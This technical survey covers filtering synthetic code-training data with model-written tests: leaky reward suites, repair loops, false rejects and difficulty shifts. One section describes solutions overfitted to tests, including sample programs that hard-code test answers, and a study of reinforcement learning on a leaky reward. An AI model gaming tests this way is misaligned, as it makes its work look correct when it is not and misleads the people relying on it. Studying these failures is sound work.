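Combining suites helped only a little. The Claude Opus 5 suite alone killed 54 percent of all the mutants, and adding the suites by GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59 percent, so 41 percent survived all three.

These scores do not give a false-accept rate for short exercises. Each mutant in the benchmark was refined to break as little else as possible. The median application has 679 reference tests, and 73 percent of the mutants fail exactly one. An ordinary wrong solution to a short problem will often fail in more obvious ways.

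*TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used wrong programs that coding agents produced while attempting the tasks, which are closer to what an execution filter has to catch. The benchmark has 300 tasks, from algorithm problems to repairs in large code repositories. Each has five valid and five invalid programs, labelled by the original benchmark's tests. A generated suite succeeds only if it accepts all five valid programs and rejects both the five invalid ones and the unrepaired starting code.

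The best of fourteen configurations, which used Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded on 28.0 percent of the tasks. Under the more common rule, which checks only the starting code and one reference solution, the same suites succeeded on 59.7 percent. On more than half of those tasks, the suite failed when the other programs were also checked.

The results also show the trade-off between rejecting wrong programs and accepting correct ones. In the table, *a* is the share of valid alternatives that the suites accepted, and *b* is the share of invalid programs they did not reject. A filter with these rates would multiply the ratio of correct to wrong solutions by *a*/*b*, as in the purity formula.

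| Model | a | b | a/b | All programs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.7% | 20.7% | 3.5 | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 77.0% | 34.0% | 2.3 | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.3% | 14.0% | 4.4 | 23.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 50.3% | 13.7% | 3.7 | 11.3% |

By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's suites would produce a purer training set than Claude Fable 5.1's but would reject more correct solutions. GLM 5.3's suites reject slightly more of the wrong programs than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but they also reject half of the correct ones.

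Li and colleagues then had two experts classify 286 failed attempts by six models. In 34.6 percent, the suite left out relevant behaviour. One suite for comparing poker hands never tested a straight with a low ace against three of a kind, so it accepted a program that failed to recognise that straight. Another 50.0 percent involved faulty checks, which can make a suite too strict or too lenient. One suite for a bracket parser included unmatched brackets but checked only the number of groups returned, so it accepted a program that threw away valid groups. The remaining 15.4 percent failed because of errors in running the tests.

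### Training with a leaky suite

Weak tests let wrong programs through, but that alone doesn't show how much those programs harm training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (July 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, rewarding each attempt that passed MBPP's human-written tests.

Zhang trained the model in two ways on the same 250 tasks, with five random seeds for each. Zhang rewarded one version for passing the original MBPP tests (3.1 per task on average) and the other for passing only the extra tests from MBPP+ (105.4 per task on average). Everything else was the same, and Zhang specified the main analyses in advance.

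Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and calculated

leakiness = (solutions that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones) / (solutions that pass the original tests)

Over all tasks, leakiness was 15.3 percent. Tasks with higher leakiness tended to have a larger share of their later rewards go to apparently wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (0.79 after controlling for difficulty). On the 77 tasks the check had flagged as leaky, 45.9 percent of rewarded attempts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the others. To run the same check on a synthetic dataset, a developer would need a second, stronger test suite with reliable expected outputs.

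Failing an extra test does not prove that a program is wrong, so Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded attempts that had failed one. Zhang confirmed that 47.6 percent were wrong, with a 95 percent interval of 36.4 to 60.5 percent. The interval is wide because many of the attempts came from the same few tasks. Causes of the other failures included faulty extra tests that rejected correct programs, inputs that broke the task's rules, differences of convention and timeouts. Under an earlier version of the audit rules, the share of wrong code was 68.8 percent. Counting failures on a larger suite can therefore greatly exaggerate how many wrong programs a smaller one accepts.

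The extra tests had little effect on the trained model. On 292 tasks not used in training, the model trained with the extra tests scored 0.2 points higher than the one trained with the original tests (90 percent interval -0.4 to 0.7). Both scored higher than the untrained model. The main difference was in the training reward, which was 8.4 points higher with the original tests and so made the model look better than it was.

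One likely reason is that the weak suite rewarded mistakes the model was already making. The share of rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests rose only from 14.5 to 15.2 percent during training. Zhang also examined 11 wrong outputs that kept earning rewards. For nine of them, untrained models gave the same output at least as often among the solutions that passed only the weak tests. Training did not appear to teach the model new ways to exploit gaps in the tests.

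The average effect is small, but effects on particular tasks may be larger. On 47 unseen tasks with leaky original tests, the version trained with the extra tests scored 1.6 points higher, but in a second model family it scored lower by a similar amount.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and found that false accepts occurred in similar places. Doubling the training from 400 to 800 steps did not make false accepts more common. These experiments all used reinforcement learning on short Python tasks with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their bound on the damage does not extend to larger models, much longer training, or supervised fine-tuning, where the student learns to reproduce the text of every wrong program that the filter keeps.

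## Solutions fitted to the tests

Program A passes the three-line suite by luck, because the suite is weak. An overfitted solution is a wrong program that passes because a model wrote, repaired or selected it to satisfy those particular tests. A model that sees a program can also fit the tests to it, by writing tests that agree with what the program does.

Adding tests can strengthen a weak suite, as [5, 5, 3] does by catching the error in Program A. But if the model sees that test while it is still working on the program, it may pass the test without solving the task. A developer will then underestimate the purity formula's *b*, the rate at which wrong programs pass, if they measure it on programs written without access to the tests.

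### Code that recognises the test inputs

The crudest overfitted solution stores the answers:

```python
# Program D
def second_largest(xs):
    if xs == [1, 2, 3]:
        return 2
    if xs == [10, 4]:
        return 4
    return -3
```

Program D passes all three tests and returns -3 for every other list. The usual measures of a suite's strength do not reveal this. The three tests run every line and take both outcomes of each "if", so line and branch coverage are complete. The mutation score is also perfect for mutants that change a number in the program, because any such change makes a test fail.

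A less obvious version keeps most of an honest attempt. Suppose the suite also contains [5, 5, 3] with the correct expected output of 3:

```python
# Program E
def second_largest(xs):
    if xs == [5, 5, 3]:
        return 3
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

This is Program A with an exception for the one test it would have failed. It still returns 6 for [6, 6, 2].

A model can copy test inputs into its code only if it sees them. In SelfCodeAlign the tests come after the response, so the response can't copy from them. The risk is greater where the problem statement includes some of the tests or where the pipeline returns failed tests to the model. It is unclear how often models copy test inputs in synthetic data. Zhang's leaky-reward experiment found natural errors and no signs of deliberate exploitation, but only in small models.

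### Repair loops

Instead of discarding a solution that fails, a pipeline can show the model the failed tests and ask for a corrected version. Ma, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *UnitCoder*, used such a loop to make more than 500,000 training programs. They started from existing code, not from invented problems:

1. A script extracts Python functions that use common software packages from a large code collection.
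2. A version of Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned on 1,140 functions with human-written tests, reads each function and writes a test suite for it.
3. The sandbox runs the function on its suite. Functions that pass go into the dataset.
4. For a function that fails, another model receives the code, the tests and the error messages, and rewrites the function.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the function passes or reaches the maximum number of rounds.
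6. A further model adds a description, comments and a consistent style to the functions that passed.

If *f*ᵣ is the function after round *r*, *u* its test suite and *e*ᵣ the error report, each repair is

fᵣ = M(fᵣ₋₁, u, eᵣ₋₁)

where M is the model that fixes bugs. The suite *u* has no round number because it never changes. The repair prompt asks for minimal changes and a solution that passes every test, and it gives the model no way to report that a test is wrong.

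Suppose Program B enters this loop with the wrong answer key from earlier, which expects 5 for [5, 5, 3]. The error report shows that the function returned 3 instead of 5. The smallest change that makes the test pass is to replace `set(xs)` with `xs`, so that duplicates count. The revised function passes the test but no longer solves the exercise correctly.

Ma and colleagues publish a real example of a repair. The function reads a text file that lists pairs of image paths, and two generated tests give it malformed files and expect an error, which it doesn't raise. The rewritten function raises errors for malformed lines and missing images. Just before raising them, it logs warnings that still begin with "Skipping", which suggests that the original skipped such lines and carried on. Either behaviour could be reasonable, and skipping is wrong here only because the tests expect an error. The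 printed version would still fail the tests, because it raises the new errors inside a block that catches every exception and only logs it.

When Ma and colleagues ran their test writer on the benchmarks' own solutions, its accuracy was 80.4 percent on HumanEval and 84.2 percent on MBPP, so its tests failed correct code roughly one time in five or six. An execution filter would discard those correct functions. A repair loop would instead have a model change them until they pass, which can replace a correct function that failed with an incorrect one that passes.

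UnitCoder's last step limits the damage from mistaken tests. The model writes each function's description after the repairs, and the student learns to write the function from its imports, its first line and that description. If a mistaken test has changed the function, the description can change with it, so the sample may still be a consistent exercise. Most synthetic exercises begin with the problem statement, so the same repair would leave a solution that contradicts the statement.

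The repaired data was useful overall. InternLM2.5-7B scored 31.1 percent on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use many software packages, after training on general code data and unchecked functions. It scored 35.2 percent when functions that had passed, some of them after repair, replaced the unchecked ones, and 39.3 percent with the descriptions and comments added. We can't tell from this comparison whether the repair loop improved on simply discarding failures, because functions that passed at once were grouped with those that needed repair. The model that wrote the tests had also learned from BigCodeBench's own tests.

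### The precedent in automatic program repair

Researchers in automatic program repair met this problem before language models could write much code. Their tools edited a faulty program until it passed a test suite. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the results of three of these tools. One of them, GenProg, had reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. Only 18 of these bugs had a repair that produced the right outputs on the tests, and only two had a correct repair.

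Most of the reported repairs amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then built a tool that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct repairs as each of the other three tools. If a test fails because of a faulty feature and no other test needs that feature, removing it is enough to pass.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) used automated tools to repair small programs by beginning students, then checked the repairs with a second test suite that the tools had not used. On programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break tests in the second suite as to fix them. The students' own repairs also overfitted, and the tools did no worse. These tools searched through edits without understanding the task, so their failure rates don't apply to language models. But a model in a repair loop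 is also given the goal of making the failing tests pass.

### Tests that record what the code does

A model that sees a solution while writing tests for it can take an expected output from either the task or the code. If it traces Program A on [5, 5, 3], it will write 5, the same wrong expected output as in the earlier example.

Showing the model the code it will test is normal practice in software testing. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) surveys 20 methods for generating assertions, of which 75 percent include the program in the prompt and 30 percent include a specification. This makes sense for regression tests, which are meant to detect later changes to a program that already works, but an execution filter has to find out whether the program works.

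Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring Verifiers*, measured how including a solution in the prompt affects the tests a model writes. They collected five solutions to each benchmark problem, from fully correct to almost entirely wrong, and had models write ten tests per problem. They scored each model by how often its tests ranked the correct solution first. The best model, o3-mini, scored 88.2 percent on HumanEval+. Every model in the comparison did markedly worse when the prompt also included a solution, even with a warning that it might be incorrect. OpenCodeInstruct's test prompt contains the same warning and the same worked example.

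*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) isolates the effect of Java code on models' judgments of assertions. Four models judged whether assertions were correct, seeing each correct assertion once with the correct program and once with a copy containing a planted fault. When shown the whole class, DeepSeek V3 accepted 55.2 percent of the correct assertions with correct code and 39.0 percent with faulty code. Acceptance was 6 to 16 percentage points lower with faulty code across all four models and all three kinds of prompt. These models are old, and judging an assertion is a different task from writing one.

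Newer evidence covers tests that a model writes itself. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults in recent changes to three Python projects and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a test for each faulty version. They then ran the tests on both the faulty and the correct code:

| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
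|---|---|---|---|
| Passes faulty code, fails correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails faulty code, passes correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that protected the fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call crashed, and the model wrote a test that required the crash.

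The procedure for accepting tests is partly responsible. The model could revise each test up to six times to make it pass on the code it was given, and existing tools normally discard tests that never pass. Charoosaei and colleagues kept these failing tests, which included every test that revealed a fault. A synthetic-data pipeline that revises tests until they pass on an unchecked solution would discard the same evidence.

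The model in this experiment saw code and a list of changes but no problem statement, so it had little other evidence of what the code was meant to do. The faults were also artificial, though Zhao and colleagues give an example of a model writing a buggy Java method's faulty behaviour into its test.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to synthetic exercises, because models wrote both the programs and the tests. Five models wrote 233,300 programs for four benchmarks, half of them from deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions. In all, 73,785 programs were faulty. The team removed faults that were easy to find and kept the hardest one per task for each model, which left 6,066.

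In the study, a test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program return something different from the correct one, and detects the fault only if its expected output also exposes the difference. Test suites chosen for high coverage or mutation score triggered 32 to 39 percent of the faults on average, but detected only 1 to 2 percent. The inputs often triggered the fault, but the expected outputs agreed with the faulty program. Because of how the study selected faults, these figures describe subtle faults, not the average wrong solution.

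### Many attempts at one problem

A solution can fit the tests even if the model that wrote it never saw them, because a pipeline can generate many programs and use the tests to select one that passes. Code Llama's pipeline did this by generating ten solutions to each exercise and keeping the first that passed.

Consider a hard problem on which 2 percent of attempts are correct. As in the earlier example, correct solutions pass 90 percent of the time and wrong ones 20 percent. The chance that a single attempt passes is

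0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.018 + 0.196 = 0.214

so one attempt yields a kept sample about 21 percent of the time. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.214)¹⁰ ≈ 0.91

The probability that a kept sample is correct is 0.018 / 0.214, or about 8 percent. Extra independent attempts at a given problem do not lower this probability, because the tenth attempt has the same chances of passing and of being correct as the first.

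They do change which problems enter the dataset. Take 100 of these hard problems and 100 easy ones on which 60 percent of attempts are correct, and keep the first passing solution to each:

| | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems with a kept solution | 62 | 100 |
| Correct solutions among them | 54 | 87 |
| Hard problems with a kept solution | 21 | 91 |
| Correct solutions among them | 2 | 8 |
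| Purity of the whole set | 67% | 50% |

Nearly all the easy problems have a passing solution after a few attempts, so most of the solutions added by further attempts are for hard problems. The larger dataset has 39 more correct solutions and about 69 more wrong ones. A developer who looks only at the number of problems with a passing solution would see it rise from 83 to 191 and might consider that a success.

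Keeping every passing attempt would leave purity at 67 percent, because the easy problems would also keep contributing samples. But it would fill the dataset with repeated solutions to those easy problems.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this shift with human-written tests. They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model, accepted the first that passed the original tests, and checked it against the much larger HumanEval+ suite. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed. Easy problems had an accepted program after few attempts, and wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests for the problems that remained. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama models, a difference Stroebl and colleagues could not explain.

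The accepted programs of weaker models were also wrong more often. Some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. When a correct program earned one point and a wrong one lost four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even if computing time carried no penalty.

Stroebl and colleagues assume that the tests never reject a correct program, which is too generous an assumption for model-written tests. They expect imperfect tests to limit training data chosen by repeated sampling as well, but they didn't train a model to check this.

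Each repair attempt uses the errors from the last, so the attempts are not independent draws. Repair is meant to raise the share of correct programs, and it can, but it can also raise the share of wrong programs that pass. If that share rose from 20 to 50 percent on the hard problems and nothing else changed, purity would fall from 8 to about 4 percent.

### Held-out tests

A held-out test is hidden from the model while it writes or repairs the solution. Program D fails almost any such test, and Program E fails one with a different repeated maximum. Smith and colleagues' second suite exposed overfitted repairs in the same way.

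Held-out tests also help after repeated sampling if they catch mistakes that the first suite misses. Suppose a second suite passes 90 percent of the correct solutions kept for the hard problems and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Purity then rises from 8 to 29 percent. If the second suite has the same gaps as the first, it passes the same wrong programs, and purity stays at 8 percent.

Splitting one model-written suite at random is a weak form of this defence. If the model wrote no tests with duplicates, Program A passes both halves. X-Coder's held-out check is similarly weak against shared errors. A second suite from a different source is more likely to cover the missing cases, but it can also introduce wrong expected outputs of its own.

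The held-out tests must also stay hidden from the model. Once a pipeline returns a held-out failure to the model for another repair, that test is part of the repair suite. Even if the model never sees the tests, retrying until a program passes them selects for programs that pass, so the result no longer gives an independent estimate of purity.

### Tests written from the statement alone

A model that writes tests without seeing the solution can't copy the code's behaviour into them. Taherkhani and colleagues recommend hiding the solution because tests based on the code create what they call a "circularity of error". But their own measurements showed that many tests written from the problem statement are invalid.

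Hamidi and colleagues tried the defence on the hard faults in their study. They took test inputs that triggered a fault, hid the program, and had a model write the expected behaviour from the task description. Detection rose by about 6.6 points on average, and from 1 to 28.6 percent in the best case. Most of the faults still went undetected, so copying from the code was not the only problem. A model can also misread the task description or work out the answer incorrectly.

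The size of the benefit is uncertain. It appeared in suites chosen by mutation score but not in those chosen by coverage. The paper's explanation is that only the assertions had changed, not the inputs, but this was true of all the suites and so does not explain the difference.

A compromise is to have the model write tests from the statement first and show it the program afterwards, as Sion and April did. But they used only correct programs, so their study doesn't show whether a faulty one would have misled the model.

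### Searching the code for test inputs

A script can parse a solution, list the constants in it and compare them with the test inputs and expected outputs. This check would flag Programs D and E and takes almost no compute.

Searching a solution for values from its tests would also flag legitimate code. A correct factorial function may contain the special case "if n is 0, return 1", which is likely to appear in its test suite as well. A Roman numeral converter needs a table of symbols and values, some of which may also appear in its tests. Whole lists or long strings that match a test are stronger evidence of fitting than small numbers, so a developer could discard the solutions that contain them and review the other flagged ones.

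A program can also special-case a test without containing the test's input. For example, Program E could return the third item of any three-item list whose first two values are equal. That gives the right answer for [5, 5, 3] but the wrong one for [5, 5, 7].

The search also cannot find wrong programs that passed because the model had many attempts. Stroebl and colleagues read ten programs that had passed the original benchmark tests and failed the larger suites. The recurring faults were logical errors, missed edge cases and slow methods. One fault was converting decimal numbers to whole numbers in a task whose basic tests used only whole numbers.

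## Correct solutions and hard problems that the filter discards

False rejects put no wrong code into the training set, but they tend to be more common on hard problems. If a developer has the teacher model write more samples and fills the gaps with whatever passes, the dataset becomes easier.

### How a correct solution fails

A correct solution can fail its tests for at least six reasons:

| Cause | Example |
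|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | The test for `second_largest([5, 5, 3])` expects 5, and the solution returns 3. |
| Several valid outputs | The task asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to 10. For [1, 9, 4, 6], the test expects 1 and 9, and the solution returns 4 and 6. |
| Formatting | The task asks for two numbers without specifying a layout. The test expects them on one line, and the solution prints them on two. |
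| Floating-point comparison | The task asks for 8 divided by 3 to within 0.001. The test expects the text "2.6666666667", and the solution prints "2.6666666666666665". |
| Timeout | The task sets no time limit. The test uses a list of ten million numbers, and the sandbox stops the program after one second. |
| Input that breaks the rules | The task asks for the average of a non-empty list. The test supplies an empty list and expects 0, and the solution crashes. |

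A trusted reference solution prevents most wrong answer keys, but the other five faults can occur even when the reference supplies every expected output.

Tasks with several valid outputs are common in programming contests. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe HardTests, a dataset of 26,600 contest problems. For 25.4 percent of the problems, comparing the text of two outputs was not enough, for example because the order of the results did not matter. The team had GPT-4o write a comparison function for each of these. The benchmark described in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) leaves such problems out. A training pipeline that left them out would lose many sound problems, while one that compared the text exactly would keep only the solutions that happened to print the expected variant.

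Test inputs that break a problem's rules can be common even in widely used datasets. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task that asks for an order in which every item comes after the items it depends on. If the dependencies in a test input form a circle, no such order exists, and correct programs may crash or print different things. In the original CodeContests dataset, whose creators made many tests by altering existing inputs, only 67.1 percent of the tests satisfied the rules of their problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* reports, citing Wang and colleagues, that the tests for more than 4,000 of the dataset's problems rejected nearly all correct submissions.

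A filter drops a solution as soon as it fails a test, but an agent still working on the problem can question the test. *CP-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that solves contest problems with the help of extra generated tests. In 19 cases, a correct program failed some of these tests because the expected outputs or test conditions were unreliable. The extra tests did not turn a success into a failure in any of these cases. The agent solved 14 of the problems both with and without the extra tests, but with them it needed 5.64 more steps on average to recover from the false alarm. In one case, it checked its formula repeatedly, including against brute-force calculations, and kept it.

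### False rejects on harder problems

He and colleagues measured how often three sets of tests reject correct programs. They took human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems, whose official verdicts they knew, and ran them on tests from TACO, CodeContests and HardTests. The table shows the share of correct submissions that each set rejected:

| Difficulty | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
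| 1 (easiest) | 11.1% | 9.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 21.2% | 14.9% | 6.4% |
| 4 and above | 26.2% | 20.1% | 10.7% |

A language model wrote TACO's test inputs directly, while generator programs produced most of the inputs in HardTests and a validator then checked them. With all three sets, the false-reject rate was roughly twice as high on the hardest problems as on the easiest. The pattern was less regular for programs written by models, probably because the models produced few correct programs for the hardest problems.

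The rates for HardTests may be too favourable: in Zhou and colleagues' larger comparison, its suites rejected about a quarter of the correct submissions.

The expected outputs in all three datasets came from known solutions. In synthetic data, wrong expected outputs could widen the gap between easy and hard problems.

### Adding tests to problems with known solutions

Adding tests can make correct solutions fail as well as wrong ones. Meta's *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* measured the two effects together, using CodeContests problems that came with correct and incorrect human solutions in Python. A model wrote programs to generate new test inputs, and the expected outputs came from agreement among the correct solutions. Of 300 randomly sampled problems, 257 received new tests.

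| | Original tests | Original and generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions that pass (*a*) | 99.99% | 89.98% |
| Wrong solutions that pass (*b*) | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| a/b | 12 | 43 |

The first figure is close to 100 percent because the team had already removed "correct" solutions that failed the original tests. The generated tests rejected a tenth of the correct solutions but also three-quarters of the wrong ones that had passed the original tests. If 20 percent of solutions were correct before filtering, these average rates would raise purity from 75 to 91 percent by the purity formula.

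The pass rate of correct solutions did not change on 121 problems and fell on 134. The median fall was 6.4 percentage points, but 20 problems lost more than 50 points, and one of them lost nearly 90. An average false-reject rate of 10 percent can therefore hide problems that have almost disappeared from the dataset.

The team also examined problems by hand to find out why correct solutions had failed. Here are five of them:

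| What the generated tests did | Correct solutions that still passed | Wrong solutions that passed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed real bugs in three supposedly correct solutions | 98.3% | 32.9% → 0% |
| Exposed real bugs in more of the supposedly correct solutions | 92.7% | 0% → 0% |
| Used inputs too expensive for many correct solutions | 11.8% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Included an input that broke the problem's rules | 48.0% | 27.6% → 0% |
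| Rejected most correct solutions even after the team removed the worst tests | 18.2% | 2.0% → 0% |

No wrong solution passed the new tests on any of the five problems, so a developer who looked only at wrong solutions would consider all five suites excellent. In the first two rows, some of the apparent false rejects were correct, because the human solutions had bugs that the original tests had missed.

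To limit the damage, the team deleted generated tests on which more than 20 percent of correct solutions timed out or more than 40 percent crashed or gave a wrong answer. They then dropped any problem that still lost more than a quarter of its correct solutions, kept fewer than five of them, or let more than 5 percent of the wrong solutions pass. This left 3,061 of the 3,928 problems. The team chose these limits partly because removing every problem on which solutions and tests disagree could leave mainly easy ones.

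A developer can't apply these rules to a synthetic exercise that has no solutions known to be correct.

### How the mix of problems changes

Even a perfect filter would change the mix of problems, because the teacher model solves hard ones less often. In the earlier example, 600 of the 1,000 solutions to easy problems were correct, compared with 200 of the 1,000 solutions to hard problems. Keeping only the correct solutions would reduce the share that come from hard problems from half to a quarter.

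False rejects shift the mix further. If each test independently fails a correct solution with probability *q*, the solution passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose *q* is 2 percent for easy problems and 10 percent for hard ones:

| Tests required | Correct easy solutions kept | Correct hard solutions kept | Share from hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (perfect filter) | 600 | 200 | 25% |
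| 1 | 588 | 180 | 23% |
| 2 | 576 | 162 | 22% |
| 4 | 553 | 131 | 19% |
| 10 | 490 | 70 | 12% |

With ten tests, the filter rejects 18 percent of correct solutions to easy problems and 65 percent of correct solutions to hard ones. The real loss would be smaller if the faulty tests were concentrated in a few suites, because a second faulty test can't reject a solution that has already failed.

If a test's expected output is wrong, generating more solutions does not help, because every correct solution fails the test. Either the problem is dropped from the dataset, or a wrong solution that matches the expected output stays in. If a task has several valid outputs but the test accepts only one, generating more solutions can help, but only if one of them happens to return that output. The filter then keeps the problem but favours solutions that make the same arbitrary choice.

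### Requiring more tests

Gureja and colleagues tested stricter filtering by training separate students on samples that had passed one, two, three or four tests. The same model and prompt produced the tests each time, and each student's data included 70,000 synthetic samples. Requiring two tests instead of one raised average pass@1 by about 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again.

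To see which problems the filters removed, the team had Command A, another Cohere model, rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 5. Stricter filters removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems (rated 4 or 5). Because the number of samples stayed fixed, samples with easier problems replaced them.

The filter surely removed some wrong solutions, because the teacher model makes more mistakes on hard problems. But it probably removed many good ones too, since 49 percent of the rejected solutions passed the junior experts' tests in the team's expert review.

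The team then varied the difficulty directly, using two new training mixes that each contained 40 percent medium problems. One had 40 percent hard and 20 percent easy problems, and the other had 20 percent hard and 40 percent easy. The student trained on the harder mix scored 6 points higher on average, twice the gain from adding a second test.

A gain of this size makes the shift towards easier problems a plausible cause of the decline after two tests, but it doesn't prove the connection, because the filters also changed the correctness of the solutions. To find enough hard samples, the team used a pass threshold of 0.6 for both mixes, so the experiment compares two difficulty levels under a relaxed filter, not a relaxed filter with a strict one. Command A rated difficulty from both the problem and its solution, so a long or complicated solution could have inflated the rating.

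The best number of tests depends on how often each additional test is wrong and how many new mistakes it catches, so two is not always best. He et al. compared their complete test suites with only the tests whose inputs a model had written directly. The complete suites rejected 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points more of the correct programs, but raised the share of passing programs that were correct by 12 to 37 points. The extra tests rejected few additional correct programs because human solutions supplied the expected outputs and a validator removed invalid inputs.

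### Lowering the pass threshold

A developer can also keep the extra tests but let a solution fail some of them. In the example with a 10 percent chance of failure per test, a correct solution to a hard problem passes all ten tests only 35 percent of the time. With τ = 0.7, it may fail up to three, and its chance of staying in the dataset is

P(at most 3 failures) = Σₖ₌₀³ C(10, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.99

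The same allowance lets in wrong solutions that fail only on unusual inputs. If a ten-test suite has one list with a repeated maximum and one list with a single item, Program A fails those two and scores 0.8. A filter with τ = 1 drops it, but one with τ = 0.7 keeps it.

Gureja and colleagues trained student models on data filtered at thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, keeping the number of samples fixed. In most of the programming languages, thresholds of 0.6 to 0.8 gave better results than a threshold of 1.

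They also compared τ = 0.7 with τ = 1 for each of their three test-writing prompts, using LBPP, a benchmark of human-written problems meant to be harder than those in similar collections.

| Test-writing prompt | Effect of lowering τ from 1 to 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Minimal (the problem only) | About 0.5 points lower |
| Structured (the problem, a solution and existing tests) | About 1 point higher |
| Contrastive (the problem and several solutions) | Higher, but by less than with structured tests |

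Gureja and colleagues explain that at a lower threshold, demanding tests still reject clearly wrong solutions, while weak tests let more of them through. The number of tests probably matters too. With three tests, a solution can score only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so at a threshold of τ = 0.7 it must still pass all three. With four tests, it can fail one, which may be the only test of an edge case.

These differences are small. LBPP has 633 problems across the four languages, so one point is about six problems, although each result is an average of three training runs. The experiments support trying a threshold below 1 when the test suites are detailed, but they don't show that 0.7 is the best value for other datasets.

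### OpenCodeReasoning's ablation

The most striking result against execution filtering comes from a dataset of human-written contest problems. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected 28,904 problems and had DeepSeek-R1 write 736,712 Python solutions, each with its reasoning. To test the filter, they took the 445,618 samples whose problems came from CodeContests, which supplies tests, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on all of these samples, on those that passed, and on an equal number that failed.

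| Training samples | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Passing only | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Failing only | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

The student trained on failing samples scored 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the one trained on passing samples, but only 0.19 points higher on CodeContests. The student trained on everything scored highest on both benchmarks, but it had almost three times as much data, and the team found elsewhere that scores kept rising as they added samples.

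When Ahmad and colleagues looked for an explanation, they found that the failing samples came from harder problems, so the two equal-sized sets differed in difficulty as well as correctness. In Gureja and colleagues' experiment, a harder mix alone added 6 points. Ahmad and colleagues' result therefore does not show that training on wrong code works better than training on correct code. To isolate correctness, they would have had to compare passing and failing solutions to the same problems.

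Harder problems may help partly because their solutions contain more reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote much longer reasoning for hard LiveCodeBench problems than for easy ones. Wu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 50,000 of their 200,000 synthetic tasks: by a model's difficulty rating, by the length of DeepSeek-R1-0528's reasoning, or at random. Training on the tasks with the longest reasoning produced the best student model. A long attempt at a hard problem may contain many useful steps even if the final program fails one test.

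The passing set may also have covered fewer different problems, because easy problems can each contribute many passing solutions. Variety of problems matters for fine-tuning. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, 64,000 tasks with one solution each gave better results than 16,000 tasks with four each or 8,000 with eight each.

The labels in the ablation were also unreliable. They came from the CodeContests tests supplied with the problems, so the result does not directly measure model-written tests. Wang and colleagues found many invalid inputs in these tests, and the original dataset has no special checkers for tasks with several valid outputs, so some of the "failing" samples were probably correct. Some of the "passing" ones were probably wrong, especially since the ablation used at most 50 tests per problem to save computing time, while the average problem has 192.7 generated tests. Such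 errors make the two groups more alike and would hide part of any benefit from correct code.

The ablation shows that filtering can make a training set worse when it removes most of the hard material. Only about a third of the samples passed. Ahmad and colleagues favoured varied problems over correct solutions and did not apply the execution filter to their final dataset.

### Tasks on which GPT-5 passed nothing

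A pipeline can also discard whole tasks that a strong model fails to solve. While building the X-Coder data, Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5 with high reasoning effort on their synthetic tasks and removed the ones on which it passed no tests, about 36.9 percent of the total. They argue that if such a capable model fails completely, the task is probably ambiguous or missing information needed to solve it.

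Their figures for the remaining tasks give this argument some support. GPT-5 passed every test on 66.98 percent of them and fewer than 20 percent of the tests on only 3.07 percent. As shares of all the original tasks, the results are roughly:

| GPT-5's result | Share of original tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed no tests | 37% |
| Passed some, but fewer than 20 percent | 2% |
| Passed at least 20 percent, but not all | 19% |
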